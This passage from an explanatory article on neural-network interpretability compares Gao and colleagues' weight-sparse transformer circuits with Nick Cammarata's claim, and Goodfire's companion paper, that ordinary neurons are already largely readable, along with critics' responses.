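The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine. The other 32 may matter for other kinds of code. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes had exactly one meaning in ordinary Python, but others did not. They are still confident that the model uses this circuit to close strings in the task.

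### What circuit size leaves out

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the researchers count edges. Their algorithm removes nodes, not individual edges, and in a dense model nearly every weight is nonzero. If a dense circuit keeps 20 residual channels and 10 neurons that read from them, all 200 edges between them count, even if only 15 have a real effect. In a sparse model, most of those edges would already be zero. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to prune edges directly, which could narrow the gap.

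Circuit size also depends on what the researchers put in place of a node they remove. Instead of freezing the node at its average, they can copy in its value from a similar prompt with a different answer. In early experiments, this made it much easier to get good scores, but the circuits were less satisfactory. For example, both prompts in a pair about a variable's type use the same variable name. Copying values between them leaves the name unchanged, so the algorithm can get a smaller but incomplete circuit by leaving out the part of the network that carries the name forward.

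A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, instead of with a constant average. It also requires that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test.

They also tested whether nodes work like on/off switches. If it matters only whether a node is on or off, an explanation can ignore its exact value. They replaced each node's range of values with two levels and measured how much performance on the tasks dropped. With the total number of weights fixed, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although the results were noisy. Models with fewer nonzero weights have smaller circuits, so the two measures can give different answers about which model is easier to explain.

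Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. To see whether the circuits made sense, they studied three of them by hand, which took about one researcher-day per circuit. They chose circuits that looked simple, and everyone who studied them was an expert who had worked on the models. They report no test of whether other people could use a circuit to predict the model's output, as participants in the apartment experiments tried to do with coefficients.

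The best evidence of understanding comes from a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. In a simplified version, a flat list has one opening bracket and a nested list has two. After 20 tokens, the averages are 0.05 and 0.10, and a threshold of 0.075 separates them.

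This account predicts two mistakes. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the model should treat it as flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model treat the list as nested. Gao and colleagues tested both cases, and the model made the predicted mistake each time. Dense models of similar ability also mistook longer nested lists for flat ones.

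These results are more convincing than the circuit's size because the predictions could have failed. The count can also leave out a lot. The final diagram has seven nodes and four edges, but Gao and colleagues had removed apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled two signals to compensate. The 59 channels and neurons they left out have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

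### The cost of the zeros

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Isolated nonzero weights do not fit into solid blocks, and finding them takes extra work. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

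They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. The 16-fold difference was therefore measured on simple tasks and small models. Gao and colleagues point out that larger models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no short description.

One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before each attention or neuron layer. The training rewards translations that keep the final predictions almost unchanged when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

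They then changed one channel in the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the channels correspond to directions in the dense model's activations, but they do not establish that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit.

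A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single nonzero weights can be explained. It covers one of OpenAI's sparse models, a pair of sparse and dense models that write simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The fraction of nonzero weights explained is more informative than the fraction of all weights explained, because a weight of zero needs no explanation. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of all weights are easy to explain even if nobody understands any of the nonzero ones.

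### Whether ordinary neurons are readable already

Training sparse models is worth the high expense only if ordinary models are hard to interpret. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons in ordinary models have one main function, so researchers can study them directly.

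His figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They refer to neuron poles, the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can respond strongly. About 90% of the poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and he did not yet understand about 2% to 4% of the poles.

Cammarata bases part of his case on InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. When he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that each responded to unrelated things. If this holds up, superposition from a shortage of neurons cannot have been the main reason that InceptionV1's neurons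 were hard to interpret.

He also reinterprets its most famous neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V shapes. He says other neurons acquire related jobs as they develop. One in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader could call this one job or three, so the number of jobs is no more objective than the number of features in an explanation with many tiny scores. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and he describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

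Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its example neurons still have unrelated meanings. He also objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron with an obvious meaning might do something quite different in combination with others.

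Much of the excitement came from comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7% from a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and only 5,203 captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activity. A neuron can have one main function and still fail that test, because a short description may not predict how strongly the neuron responds.

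According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The earlier figure of 1.7% used a different criterion, so the increase does not measure progress on a single scale. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi makes the same objection to the comparison with 90%, though he considers the essay an important advance. He also quotes an observer who said that some interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, the lead author of the sparse transformer paper, found the essay merely fine.

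### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, appeared on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results are not a direct check on his percentages for Qwen3-32B. All five researchers, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire.

They found that neurons affect the model mainly when they are strongly active, and that the model needs few of them at a time. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

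Most neurons had only one group of related functions, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings. They also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, and tested whether another model could use these to predict the neurons' behaviour:

- The descriptions identified passages that activated a neuron with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy comparison, since a description of a neuron for Colorado could pass by mentioning American places in general.
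- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that the researchers' method could have repaired.

The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because it depends on how strongly the neuron responds to each token. It supports Cammarata's view better than his own percentages do. But a language model simulated the neuron, so the test does not show that a person could.

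Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in ordinary models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the latents of sparse autoencoders. This is some evidence that the connections between neurons are few enough to follow, which would not be guaranteed even if every neuron had only one function. The result is compatible with the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues measured, because they compared sparse models with dense ones, not neurons with latents. Gao and colleagues' dense models were also small, and Cammarata reports that neurons become more specialised as models grow. A fairer test of weight sparsity would use larger dense models and an algorithm that can remove individual edges.
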